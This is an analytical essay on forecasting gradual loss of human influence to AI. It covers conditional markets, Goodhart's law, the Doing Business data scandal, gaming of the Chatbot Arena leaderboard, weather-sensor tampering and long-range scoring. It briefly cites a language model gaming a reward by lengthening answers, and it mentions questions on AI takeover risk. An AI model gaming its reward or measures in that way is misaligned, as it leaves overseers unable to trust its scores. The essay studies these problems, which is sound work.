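The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a system called futarchy, in which prediction markets choose policies. People trade on an agreed measure of welfare in two markets, one whose trades stand only if the government adopts a policy and one whose trades stand only if it doesn't. The government then adopts the policy if the prices imply higher welfare with it than without it. Critics object that these prices are ordinary conditional forecasts, so in the example the government would reject a guarantee that helps.

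Defenders can answer that adoption misleads traders only when it reveals something they didn't know, such as unpublished figures on layoffs. If traders can already see that a slump has begun, they will compare 54% with 52% and favour the guarantee. On this view, the government should publish its information before trading ends and then follow the prices mechanically.

That would remove much of the bias, but officials often have information they can't publish. If there is any chance they will overrule the market, traders have to guess why they would. A trader who thinks ministers adopt guarantees only when they have seen terrible figures will bid the price down, even if the public figures look fine.

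Random adoption is a more reliable remedy. The government could announce that nine times in ten it will decide as usual and void all the trades, and that otherwise it will toss a coin and let the trades count. A coin toss reveals nothing about the economy, so traders in the example would expect 60.4% with the guarantee and 58.4% without it, and the difference would be the true effect of two points.

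However, each market would then count only 5% of the time, so forecasters would again have little reward for being careful. The government would also have to follow the random result, even if that meant refusing help in a slump. A lottery among regions is easier to defend. If a country can afford to start a programme in only half of its counties this year, drawing lots is a fair way to choose them, and forecasts for both halves will resolve.

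An agency could randomly choose fifty benefit offices to receive AI software, although nobody can randomly assign rapid AI progress to a whole country. Forecasters could predict how many officials in the offices with and without the software will still be able to decide a case unaided after three years. This experiment would directly measure cause and effect for one small part of the gradual disempowerment thesis. It would miss effects that appear only at national scale, such as a government no longer depending on its citizens' taxes.

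### Five years after what?

A conditional question also needs a condition that someone can check. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) is a series of 33 questions about the world five years after AGI arrives. Unless they state otherwise, the questions also assume that AGI hasn't caused human extinction. The announcement, *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, mentions questions about the percentage of people living in poverty, whether anything has undermined nuclear deterrence, and whether a "long reflection" is under way, meaning a period in which humanity works out its values before making irreversible choices.

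Poverty seems the easiest of these to resolve, because international bodies publish figures for it. But the condition is too vague to determine which year's figure to use. Suppose AI can do nearly all office work by 2028 and nearly all physical work by 2034. The question would resolve on poverty in 2033 or in 2039, depending on whether the definition of AGI includes physical work.

A vague condition can be worse than a vague outcome, because it affects all 33 questions at once. It is also harder to notice. Two forecasters who predict poverty rates of 5% and 10% might appear to disagree about economics, when one is imagining a clever office assistant and the other a machine that can do any job. If AI improves gradually, there may be no year in which AGI clearly arrives, just as there may be no year in which people clearly lose their influence.

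Karger and colleagues' scenarios have a milder form of the problem. A panel would have to choose between them in 2030, which could be hard because software might match the rapid description while robots matched the slow one. But the descriptions are concrete enough to argue about, and the outcomes have fixed dates, so a dispute about AI wouldn't change which year's statistics to use. Someone writing questions about life after AGI could likewise ask about poverty in 2035 and state exactly which tasks AI must be able to do by 2030.

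The assumption of survival also affects how to interpret the forecasts. The announcement's author, then on Metaculus' staff, put the probability of doom at about 60%. By that estimate, the questions cover a minority of possible futures, probably those in which people managed AI unusually well. An optimistic poverty forecast would then be weak evidence about whether building AGI was a good idea.

The economic survey handled extinction differently, with instructions to enter growth of −100% if economic activity ceased. A few respondents entered that figure as their 10th percentile, so their forecasts included the possibility of disaster, but this hardly affected the group's medians.

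### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Forecasts of a slow loss of influence are also difficult to score because people may act on them. Suppose AI drafts nearly all of a government's decisions on benefit claims. A forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that officials will be unable to decide claims themselves by 2032 if nothing changes, but only a 20% chance if a new rule makes them handle some claims unaided. She publishes the 70%, the alarmed government passes the rule, and the officials keep their skills. Her Brier score is 0.49, worse than if she had said 50%, although her warning may have been right and useful.

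She could allow for the reaction in her forecast. If she thought the rule had an even chance of passing, her overall forecast would be 45%. But that figure combines the size of the danger with the chance that people will respond to it, so a minister who read it might see less need for the rule.

Sometimes no published forecast can be right. Suppose the government will pass the rule only if the published forecast is above 50%. If the forecaster publishes 70%, the rule passes and the true chance is 20%, but if she publishes 20%, the rule fails and the true chance is 70%. Every other figure is wrong too, because the true chance is always either 20% or 70%.

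A forecaster can avoid this problem by making two conditional forecasts, a 70% chance that officials will lose their skills without the rule and a 20% chance with it. Neither probability changes when the government reads the forecasts. If the rule passes, the first forecast is void, so it can't count as a failed prediction, and only the second is scored. If the officials then keep their skills, her Brier score is 0.04.

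The survey's policy questions include this kind of baseline, a forecast of participation if the United States adopted none of the six policies by the end of 2026. Also assuming rapid progress, the median economist expected 55.5% in 2050. If Congress passed one of the policies before 2027, that forecast would be void.

A void warning hasn't been proved right either. The government in the example will never learn whether its officials would have lost their skills. To test such warnings, forecasters need many places that face the same danger and respond differently. If twenty countries use similar software and eight pass the rule, forecasters can still score the warnings for the other twelve.

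The eight countries may have adopted the rule because their officials were already struggling. If so, the rule could look useless or even harmful, like the job guarantee. Forecasters can reduce this bias by comparing countries whose officials had similar skills before the software arrived, as long as somebody tested them then.

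## When a measure is gamed: the Doing Business index and markets on the best AI model

If a government starts testing whether its officials can still decide cases unaided, their agencies have a reason to coach them for the test. Scores may then rise while everyday skills keep declining. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) repeats the economist Charles Goodhart's original remark from 1975, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people put pressure on them for purposes of control.

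### Four ways to lose the meaning

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four types, any of which could affect a measure of human influence. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the four types.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a measure and a goal are imperfectly correlated, so whoever comes top on the measure probably owes part of the result to something else. Suppose a government ranks its agencies by how often officials overrule their software, hoping to find the ones where people have kept the most control. The top agency may have confident officials, but it may also just have bad software. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models the problem as:

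M = G + ξ

Here M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the gap between them. If G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, an agency that is 20 points above average on the measure will be about 10 points above average on the goal. The measure overstates the agency's lead, but a higher score still goes with a better result on the goal. If very large gaps are more common than very large differences in the goal, a higher M can go with a lower G among the top scores. This could happen if most agencies misreported by a point or two while a few counted every automated letter as an official's decision.

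Extremal Goodhart occurs when pressure pushes a measure outside the range where it used to work. Among governments that hold a few public consultations a year, those that hold more probably listen more. A ministry that used AI to run 3,000 a year would score far better, but citizens couldn't read them all, let alone reply.

In causal Goodhart, the measure correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a language model whose longer answers are better because they contain more information. Rewarding length alone produces longer answers that are no better. Similarly, turnout may be high in countries where people think their votes matter, but a government could raise turnout by fining non-voters without becoming more responsive to voters.

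In adversarial Goodhart, someone deliberately manipulates the measure. If a regulator let a bank use AI only while people made half of its lending decisions, the bank could raise its count of human decisions by splitting each routine approval into five steps and having a clerk sign every one.

Forecasters can partly correct for the regressional type by discounting extreme results. Correcting for an adversary is harder, because the adversary can respond to the correction.

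### What Doing Business measured

The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries on their business regulations, as the Center for Global Development's *The Data Manipulation Scandal That Could Topple the Heads* explains. Its indicators included starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. An index of human influence would face similar problems, since it would also reduce a country's institutions to a score its government cared about.

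Governments cared enough about their Doing Business rankings to design reforms around them, and the Bank encouraged this. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a law firm's report to the Bank's board, describes how Chinese officials complained in 2017 about their country's ranking. The Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, urged them to enact reforms that would raise it under the existing method. He said he gave the same answer to every country that complained.

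The Bank also sold advice to governments, including advice on the regulations that the report scored. After Saudi Arabia, a large customer, got a disappointing result in the 2019 edition, Bank staff tried to build the report's indicators into the country's advisory contracts. The Bank therefore earned money by helping countries score well in its own report, and employees told the investigators that this was a conflict of interest.

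A reform made to improve a country's ranking can still help people, for example by letting them open a company in days instead of weeks. But the Bank's data for China came only from Beijing and Shanghai, so reforms limited to those two cities could raise the whole country's score.

### How China stayed in 78th place

In October 2017 the Doing Business team finished the 2018 edition, which ranked China 85th, down from 78th. China's score had improved, but the scores of countries ranked near it had improved more. At the time, the World Bank's leaders were negotiating with member countries, including China, over an increase in the Bank's capital.

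According to Machen and colleagues, Kim's aides asked the team to recalculate China's result with Hong Kong's data included, which would have put it 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled that out for political reasons. Someone then suggested using the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of a weighted average, but that would have raised rival countries' scores too. The team's leaders then looked for data points they could plausibly dispute without doing much damage to the rest of the report. They changed three, which raised China's score by nearly a point and returned it to 78th.

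Georgieva told Devex that she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her role (*World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*). The investigators found no proof that Kim had ordered the changes, and they did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct.

They also found that staff had altered Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition to move the country above Jordan on a list of the most improved countries, after a check had found Jordan's data correct. Staff had also withheld credit for three reforms in Azerbaijan, which lowered its score by nearly two points. The manager whom the investigators held responsible said that leaving those reforms out was the right decision.

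Staff reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, and the Bank paused the next edition. In September 2021 it ended the series, saying that trust in its research was vital (World Bank, 2021).

### A clear question with the wrong answer

Suppose a platform had asked in early 2017, "Will China rank 80th or better in *Doing Business 2018*?" This question passes the clairvoyance test because anyone could look up the ranking. It would have resolved Yes, although the data the team had before the pressure began would have made the answer No.

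A forecaster who gave Yes a 20% chance would have had a Brier score of 0.64 instead of 0.04. Someone who knew little about Chinese regulation but a lot about the Bank's capital negotiations might have done much better.

The Bank's own review of the data came out in December 2020, more than three years after the question would have resolved. A platform could reopen old questions after such a review, but then no resolution would be final, and a prediction market can't easily take money back from traders.

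A question about China's score instead of its rank would have been less affected by the alteration, which moved the rank by seven places but the score by less than a point. A forecast of the score with a spread of several points would have lost little accuracy.

Neither version can resolve a question about a later year. A question asked in 2017 about the 2025 edition would have lost its resolution source in 2021. The Bank promised a new approach to assessing business conditions, but a platform that accepted the replacement would face the same difficulty that the Census Bureau's reworded survey posed.

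### Which company has the best AI model?

Some prediction markets rely entirely on a ranking that companies have strong reasons to influence. On Polymarket, people can bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. The contract's rules, listed on Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026*, define "best" as first place on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. If an exact tie remains, the company first in alphabetical order wins, so Google would beat xAI.

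Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) ÷ 400))

If model A leads model B by 17 points, it should win about 52% of the votes between them. So a company can have the "best" model even though voters prefer its nearest rival's model almost half the time.

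The result can also depend on whether the leaderboard's "style control" setting is on. This setting adjusts scores for features such as the length and formatting of answers. The contract described in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December* used style control, while the one in Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17* did not. Two contracts on the best model on the same day could therefore pay out for different models if only one used style control.

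The April contract used the leaderboard's "Score" column, and the one in Accrue's *Best AI model on May 8* used its "Rank" column. This change should rarely affect the winner, because the May rules break ties in rank by score. The rules for what happens if the leaderboard disappears permanently matter more. The contract on companies at the end of 2026 will in that case resolve by "another resolution source", which it doesn't name. Polymarket Explorer's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31* describes a contract that would instead resolve No, regardless of how capable the models were.

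### Twenty-seven private tests

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions this way before releasing Llama 4. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories in the same period. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

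To see how much private testing could help, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other companies' or laboratories' models could sit in a gap like that; in this case four models did. The margin of error was about 21 points either way, so the difference was probably luck. But a company that may discard the lower score gets to keep its luck. If each copy's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 11 points, which is what that margin implies, the best score will on average exceed the true one by:

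| Identical copies tested | Average gain from luck |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 3 | 9 points |
| 10 | 17 points |
| 27 | 22 points |

Real variants differ in quality too, so the gain from choosing among them can be larger. Two versions of a bigger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation but report its result inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

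Choosing the better of two different models is normal product development, and the winner may deserve its score, but a company can choose the version that suits Chatbot Arena's voters instead of the one that is most useful elsewhere. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of the leaderboard's data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test that closely tracks the leaderboard, with limited benefit on other tasks. They also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

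When the study appeared, the leaderboard's organisers replied that they published scores only for released models, that it made no sense to list scores for models nobody else could try, and that every company was welcome to submit more models. This answers the complaint about secrecy better than the one about luck, because a released model's score is still too high if it includes the votes that led the company to choose it. Counting only votes cast after the release would remove that error, but companies could still gain an advantage by tailoring a model to the voters.

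By December 2025 the leaderboard applied style control by default, which reduces the reward for long and heavily formatted answers. This doesn't help traders who bet on contracts that resolve with the setting off.

The organisers' own choices also affected the results, and a publisher can distort a measure in this way without anyone deciding to falsify it. Models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with at most 3.3% for the start-up Reka. The organisers had almost stopped including 205 of the 243 public models without announcing it, and their official list of retired models had only 47 names. Singh and colleagues think some of these problems may have built up gradually, through concessions to large companies.

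### A weather sensor in Paris

A trader can also try to change the resolution source. The best-documented suspected case involves Polymarket's contracts on the highest daily temperature in Paris, which resolved based on readings from a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport.

On the evening of 15 April 2026, the sensor's reading rose from 16.9 to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity fell sharply. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Polymarket* (2026) reports that no neighbouring station recorded anything similar. According to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, one trader made more than $21,000 by betting that 18°C would not be the day's highest temperature. After an earlier spike, on 6 April, a user won about $14,000. Antena 3's *Metoda incredibilă prin care a fost manipulat un pariu pe meteo* says that this user had staked only a few dozen dollars from a two-day-old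 account.

The French weather service Météo-France examined the instrument and its data, then complained to the police about tampering. Weather enthusiasts suggested that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer, but *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reported that nobody had confirmed the cause. The evidence for interference is strong, but it doesn't show who was responsible.

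Polymarket moved the contracts to a sensor at another airport, Le Bourget. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ reports that Polymarket made no announcement and didn't reverse the payouts. In July, France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block the site (Mamudi, 2026, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*).

Other cases from 2026 involve different kinds of abuse:

- An Israeli journalist said that Polymarket users had pressured him to change a story about missile strikes. If traders had succeeded, they would have altered a news report that a contract might rely on.
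- The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US market regulator, found that the former congressman George Santos had traded on whether he would attend the State of the Union address while posting misleading statements about his plans. Mondaq's *CFTC Targets George Santos For Manipulative Trading In State Of The Union* describes the settlement, under which he gave up about $17,500 in profits and paid a penalty of the same size. Santos had influence over the event and didn't need to touch the source.
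- US authorities charged a Google engineer with using the company's unpublished search rankings to make about $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to Mondaq's *Insider Trading Meets Prediction Markets*. They accuse him of knowing the results early, not of changing them.

None of these is a confirmed case of a trader falsifying a resolution source.

### When does a forecast add pressure?

A forecasting question gives people a new reason to distort a measure only if money, reputation or policy depends on the answer. Much of the distortion described above would have happened without any forecasts:

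| Who distorts the measure | Example | Likely motive | Needs a forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The party it measures | Meta tests 27 variants | Publicity for a new model | No |
| The publisher | The World Bank changes China's data | Relations with a member country | No |
| A trader | Someone heats a thermometer | Winning a bet | Yes |
| An official | President Trump renames AI "Super Intelligence" | Politics | No |

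The official in the last row may never have heard of the forecasting questions he affects, and one order can change the wording of many surveys at once.

For a trader, tampering pays if:

Chance of success × winnings > cost + chance of getting caught × penalty

Suppose a trader can heat a sensor at almost no cost for an 80% chance of winning $20,000, and considers the punishment as bad as losing $300,000. Tampering is worth the risk if the chance of getting caught is below about 5%. Nobody would falsify the national accounts for a share of the $35,000 in prizes for Metaculus's labour forecasts, because the work would be far harder and the gain smaller.

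Attaching a policy to a forecast changes this calculation. Suppose a law stopped ministries from buying more AI whenever forecasters gave officials less than a 50% chance of still being able to decide cases unaided in five years. An AI supplier with a large contract at stake would want to raise that probability. It could offer the ministry easier tests for its officials, or it could bet in the prediction market to push the price up. Polymarket Explorer's *Best AI model on June 20* shows only about $8,000 of trading by 105 people, and a few thousand dollars could probably move the price in a market that size, at least until other traders responded.

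Reputation can have the same effect even when no money is at stake. A minister who promises that human control will improve might press statisticians for a better figure if newspapers report the forecast every month. A forecast that nobody reports or acts on adds no such pressure.

### Defences and what they cost

Using several sources makes tampering harder. If the Paris contract had used the median of three airports' sensors, readings of 18, 18 and 22°C would have given 18°C, and a cheat would have had to heat two thermometers to raise the result. Le Bourget is still a single source. But extra sources help only if they measure the same thing, which the surveys of firms' AI use don't, and a composite measure adds disputes over how to weight the sources.

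Measuring over a longer period also helps. A daily maximum temperature can depend on a few minutes, but a rise of 4°C lasting 12 minutes would change a monthly average by about a thousandth of a degree. Averaging wouldn't have helped with Doing Business, because the altered data stayed in the report.

Audits can catch that kind of falsification. Machen and colleagues recommended regular outside checks, access to the data for other researchers and tighter limits on who could see rankings before publication. Limiting early access takes little effort and might have prevented the changes to China's data, which began after the president's office received the draft rankings. Their full investigation, by contrast, collected about five million documents and came almost four years after the altered report. A platform that waited that long to resolve a question would tie up traders' money and delay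 everyone's feedback.

Question writers can also choose measures that are hard to fake. For example, an outside examiner could pick one of an agency's offices at random, switch off its AI for a week and count how many cases the staff decided correctly. An agency could prepare by training staff in every office, but then its staff would have the skills the test is meant to measure. Claimants would wait longer during the test week, so few agencies would agree to frequent tests.

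AI companies can train models on published tests, so those tests quickly become less useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, says that leading AI benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years. The report, which language models largely drafted under researchers' direction, recommends keeping questions secret, replacing them regularly and relying on several imperfect signals. But outsiders can't check secret questions for errors, and replacing questions makes it harder to compare results across years.

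For Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues proposed permanently publishing every score and limiting how many private variants each company can test at a time, for example to three. By the earlier calculation, choosing the best of three identical copies would gain 9 points on average instead of 22. Publishing every score would let readers see how many attempts a company had made, though companies might then submit fewer unfinished models for public testing.

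Small stakes remove much of a trader's reason to cheat, but also much of the reason to research a question carefully. They would not have deterred someone from using a hairdryer on a weather station if a few dollars could still win thousands, so a platform would have to limit the possible winnings as well as the size of each bet. It could also allow larger bets only on questions whose sources other people have reasons to watch. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who reported the Paris readings, told Bloomberg (republished in The Straits Times) that he spotted them quickly because his firm certifies insurance policies for clients at the airport and so monitors the station closely.

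## Questions that resolve too late to score: long-range tournaments and expert panels

In 2022 Metaculus asked forecasters to predict 30 measures of the state of the world up to a century ahead. The measures came from Our World in Data, a website that publishes long-run statistics, and included world population, trust in government and the number of people living in liberal democracies. Hardly anyone who made a forecast for 2122 will live to see it scored. Forecasts of a slow loss of human influence have a milder version of this problem, because the loss could take decades to show.

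### Forecasting the year 2122

Forecasters predicted each measure's value for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. About twenty Pro Forecasters took part, and at least ten of them answered each of 20 questions. Anyone could answer all 30 questions. On average, 19 forecasters answered each public question.

Metaculus offered $8,000 for accuracy on the 2023 forecasts and another $8,000 for 2025. For the three later years it offered $4,000 in total, all for comments, so forecasters had no financial reason to be right about 2032 or beyond. Metaculus's later labour tournament, however, will pay for accuracy in 2036.

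The forecasts were vaguer for later years. Forecasters expected 40 to 50% of people in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to trust their governments in 2023, and roughly 30 to 60% in 2032. For 2122, they treated trust as close to a random walk and doubted that the OECD would still exist. They thought most people would probably live under something like liberal democracy by then. Of their three political scenarios, they rated an "authoritarian lock-in", in which a powerful entity oppresses a small human population, as the least likely.

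Some forecasters expected their own questions to stop making sense. They thought nearly every company might count as an AI company by 2052, which would make "investment in AI companies" meaningless. They also thought American productivity, measured as output per hour worked, might no longer have much to do with how many people worked or for how long. If AI kept output constant while people worked a tenth of the hours, measured productivity would rise tenfold.

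Metaculus's rules allow for some of this. Metaculus uses the first credible figure that Our World in Data publishes and ignores later revisions. If the data stop, it can choose another source or resolve the question as ambiguous. Most questions also resolve as ambiguous if humanity goes extinct or if world GDP falls below $100 billion, which Metaculus treats as the end of developed society. The GDP and population questions are exceptions, and the forecasters gave a 16% chance that fewer than 500 million people would be alive in 2122. Someone who read only the forecasts for poverty or life expectancy would miss that risk.

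The rules have no such provision for disempowerment. If AI systems ran a rich economy in which people had no say, most of the questions could still resolve.

By October 2026 two of the five dates had passed, so Metaculus could score at most 60 of the 150 forecasts. Some of the forecasters' written reasoning can also be checked. They expected many developed countries to have a recession in 2023, but the American economy kept growing. Several expected Thailand to legalise same-sex marriage by 2032, and it did so in January 2025. Neither result is much help in judging the forecasts for 2122. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that the long-range forecasts in a tournament read more like opinion polls than predictions. That seems fair for forecasts a century ahead, but there is some evidence that people can do better over 25 years.

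### What happened to forecasts from 1988 and 1997

In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Both times, he asked people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with a test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked whether borders would change or regions secede. The last of these forecasts could not be scored until 2022.

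Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock counted participants as experts on a subject if they had worked on it professionally. The 1997 group included eleven experts on nuclear weapons and nine on borders. Participants spent about a minute on each country. The researchers define "slow-motion variables" as those that change in 5 to 25% of cases over 25 years.

These are the average Brier scores, with the result of always predicting no change for comparison:

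| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: no change | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

Experts and non-experts both forecast more accurately than an assumption of no change over 10 and 25 years, but expertise helped only with nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, the nuclear experts gave an average chance of 72% to declarations that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the other forecasters. On borders, the experts gave 37% to changes that happened, slightly less than the non-experts' 41%. Errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons when forecasts covered longer periods.

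The nuclear experts were ahead at five years and stayed ahead at 25, while the border experts had no lead at either point. If that pattern is general, the scores for 2023 and 2025 in the Our World in Data tournament would help to show whose forecasts for 2052 deserve more weight. But two subjects are weak evidence for a general pattern. The nuclear results depend on only three countries that declared themselves nuclear powers (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and Tetlock and colleagues describe the questions as easy and from a calm period of history.

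One event could have reversed the ranking. The nuclear experts gave nuclear war within ten years a 5% chance, compared with 13% from the other forecasters. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have had the worse average Brier score on the nuclear war questions, at 0.85 against 0.73.

Many forecasters also let risk build up too slowly. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance in the next five years, and expects the risk to stay the same, should give it this chance over 25 years:

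1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

Most people who started at 10% or more gave a lower long-range figure than this formula implies. A forecaster who made the same mistake about human influence would underestimate how much a small but persistent risk adds up over a generation.

However, the study's variables are slow in a different sense from gradual disempowerment. A country's nuclear status stays the same for decades and then changes on the day of a test, whereas gradual disempowerment has no single day of change. The study shows that some people can forecast rare events 25 years ahead, which is encouraging for threshold questions such as CX30, but it provides little evidence about forecasts of a steady decline.

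### Why markets misprice distant events

In prediction markets, the low annual return on distant contracts also distorts prices. Suppose traders can bet on whether officials will have lost the ability to decide benefit claims in ten years, and a "No" share costs 95 cents. A trader who is certain of No will make 5 cents on 95, or about 0.5% a year. In a savings account paying 4%, the same 95 cents would grow to $1.41.

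To match the savings account, a No share would have to cost 68 cents or less. Yes could therefore stay at 32 cents even if every well-informed trader thought the event impossible, because none of them would gain by pushing the price down. Anyone who read the price as a probability would see a 32% risk.

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) uses a model by the economist Werner Antweiler to explain why these errors push prices towards 50%. Suppose an event has a 20% chance. If Yes costs 18 cents, buying it returns 11% on average. If Yes costs 22 cents, No costs 78 cents, and buying No returns only 2.6% on average. Both prices are wrong by two cents, but correcting the one that is too high ties up more than four times as much money per share. Unlikely events therefore tend to stay overpriced, and likely events tend to stay underpriced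 for the same reason.

Two of the largest markets now pay interest on the money in open contracts. Kalshi began in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, and in early 2026 they paid 3.25% and 4%. At 4%, the No share would earn 3.8 cents a year as long as its price stayed at 95 cents. If the trader reinvested this at the same rate, the share would yield $1.46 after ten years, slightly more than the savings account, so the trader would have a reason to correct the price. The share is still riskier than a savings account, since the interest shrinks if the price falls and a wrong bet loses the whole stake.

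These policies are too recent to have produced much evidence from real long-term markets, so Maresca simulated 400 markets. Each had ten traders run by the language model GPT-5.2. Each trader had $10,000 and some information about an event whose true chance was 5% or 95%. The contracts paid out after either four days or two years. Traders could also put their money in a safe asset earning 4% a year or a risky one averaging 10%.

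| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Two years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of traders' wealth in the market | 75% | 17% | 62% |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 2.3 cents |

The longer wait added only 0.72 points of error, and interest removed about 83% of that. In Maresca's extension of Antweiler's model, the added error was about 6 points. An earlier study of real markets by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points in contracts with more than 100 days left. Maresca suggests that some of the apparent mispricing in real markets may be genuine uncertainty, because traders know less about distant events.

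The simulation may also understate the problem for slow social change. By the savings-account calculation, a contract on an impossible event could stay at about 7.5 cents over two years but 32 cents over ten. Maresca had also dropped cautious traders after a pilot in which they rarely bought contracts, so those who remained were more willing to take part than many people would be. A language model told to have a "medium" tolerance for risk may not handle money as a person would.

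The increase in participation may matter more than the small gain in accuracy, since a market with more money in it is harder to manipulate. Traders in a ten-year market would still have to trust the platform to survive and keep paying interest. They would also wait ten years to learn whether their judgement was good.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring, from the 2022 report on existential risk by Karger and colleagues, gives forecasters feedback within days. It works like this:

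1. A researcher chooses forecasters with good records and randomly divides them into two separate teams.
2. Both teams forecast the outcome, for example the chance that most people will have lost their influence over government by 2100.
3. Each team also predicts the other team's median forecast.
4. The researcher compares these predictions with the actual medians and rewards the closest.

Suppose the first team's median is 12%. If predictions are scored by squared error, as in the Brier score, a member of the second team who predicted 15% scores 0.0009, and one who predicted 40% scores 0.078.

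The method relies on each team knowing that the other team's forecasters are skilled, have access to the same evidence and are trying to predict its answer in turn. Because the teams cannot coordinate on a number, each team's best guess at the other's answer should usually be its best guess at the truth.

Other strategies could also work. If everyone lazily answered 50%, nobody would gain by being the only one to think harder, which is what game theory calls an equilibrium. Karger and colleagues want rules that make lazy guessing and collusion impractical or unattractive, so that careful forecasting is the only equilibrium left. Separating the teams makes collusion harder, and choosing people who care about the answer makes laziness less likely.

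Karger and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment that compared this method with ordinary scoring, and report that the two kinds of score were highly correlated, at least in the short run. People who predict other skilled forecasters well therefore also tend to predict events well. But the comparison is only possible for events that have already happened, so it can't show that the same holds for forecasts about the year 2100.

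Two teams can also share an error. If both have a median of 10% when the evidence supports 40%, everyone who predicted that the other team's median would be 10% gets a perfect score. A forecaster who has spotted the mistake still scores best by predicting 10%, because she would lose points for predicting 40%. Choosing only the best forecasters doesn't solve this. Two teams of the nuclear experts in Tetlock's study would probably have agreed that the risk of war was low, and a war would have shown that both were too confident.

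Karger and colleagues accept that reciprocal scores are an imperfect substitute for real outcomes. They would trust these scores only when they demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or help predict something that can be checked. They also recommend "shadowing", or pairing every slow question with a reciprocal one, so that researchers can eventually compare the two. This would expose a shared error that also affected shorter-range forecasts, but an error that affected only long-range forecasts would go undetected until those questions resolved.

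Researchers could get an earlier hint by publishing both each forecaster's own estimate and their prediction of the other team's. If many forecasters put the chance of lost influence at 40% but expect the other team to say 10%, they may know something the consensus has missed. Reciprocal scoring still gives people a reason to work carefully on questions that resolve too late to score, but agreement between the teams shouldn't count as confirmation of the forecast.

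### Letting a panel decide

The alternative to reciprocal scoring, which needs no resolution, is to appoint people who will provide one. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and hosted on the forecaster Nuño Sempere's website, leaves many of its answers to a resolution council. The council would estimate, for example, what percentage of GDP goes to salaries in various years up to 2100. Statistical offices publish similar figures now, but a council could still give an answer if those offices stopped publishing them or changed their definitions.

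The council would also estimate how much labour had been automated since 2023. The list defines this by comparing the hours people needed to produce something in 2023 with the hours they need later. If a hospital's letters took 1,000 hours in 2023 and the same letters take 350 in 2040, AI and other tools have automated 65% of that work. Close substitutes count too, such as an ordering screen in place of a waiter. According to the list, each estimate might need a small research project.

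A panel can't settle every question. One question on the list is how much risk of extinction or permanent AI takeover would come from the first training run many times larger than GPT-4's. According to a note beside it, a council "wouldn't necessarily have more information than other forecasters". A panel would have the same problem judging whether people had permanently lost their influence, but it could examine whether people could still take back a particular power if they tried.

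Here is a draft of such a question, for a platform to open in 2027:

"On 30 June 2036, could civil servants take back all decisions on England's main disability benefit from AI systems within six months?"

The question counts only if, by that date, AI systems decide most claims or recommend their outcomes. It resolves Yes only if ministers could end the arrangement without the supplier's consent. Officials must also be able, within six months, to decide claims as fast as they arrive and about as accurately as officials did in 2027. They may use software, but not software that recommends an outcome or summarises the evidence.

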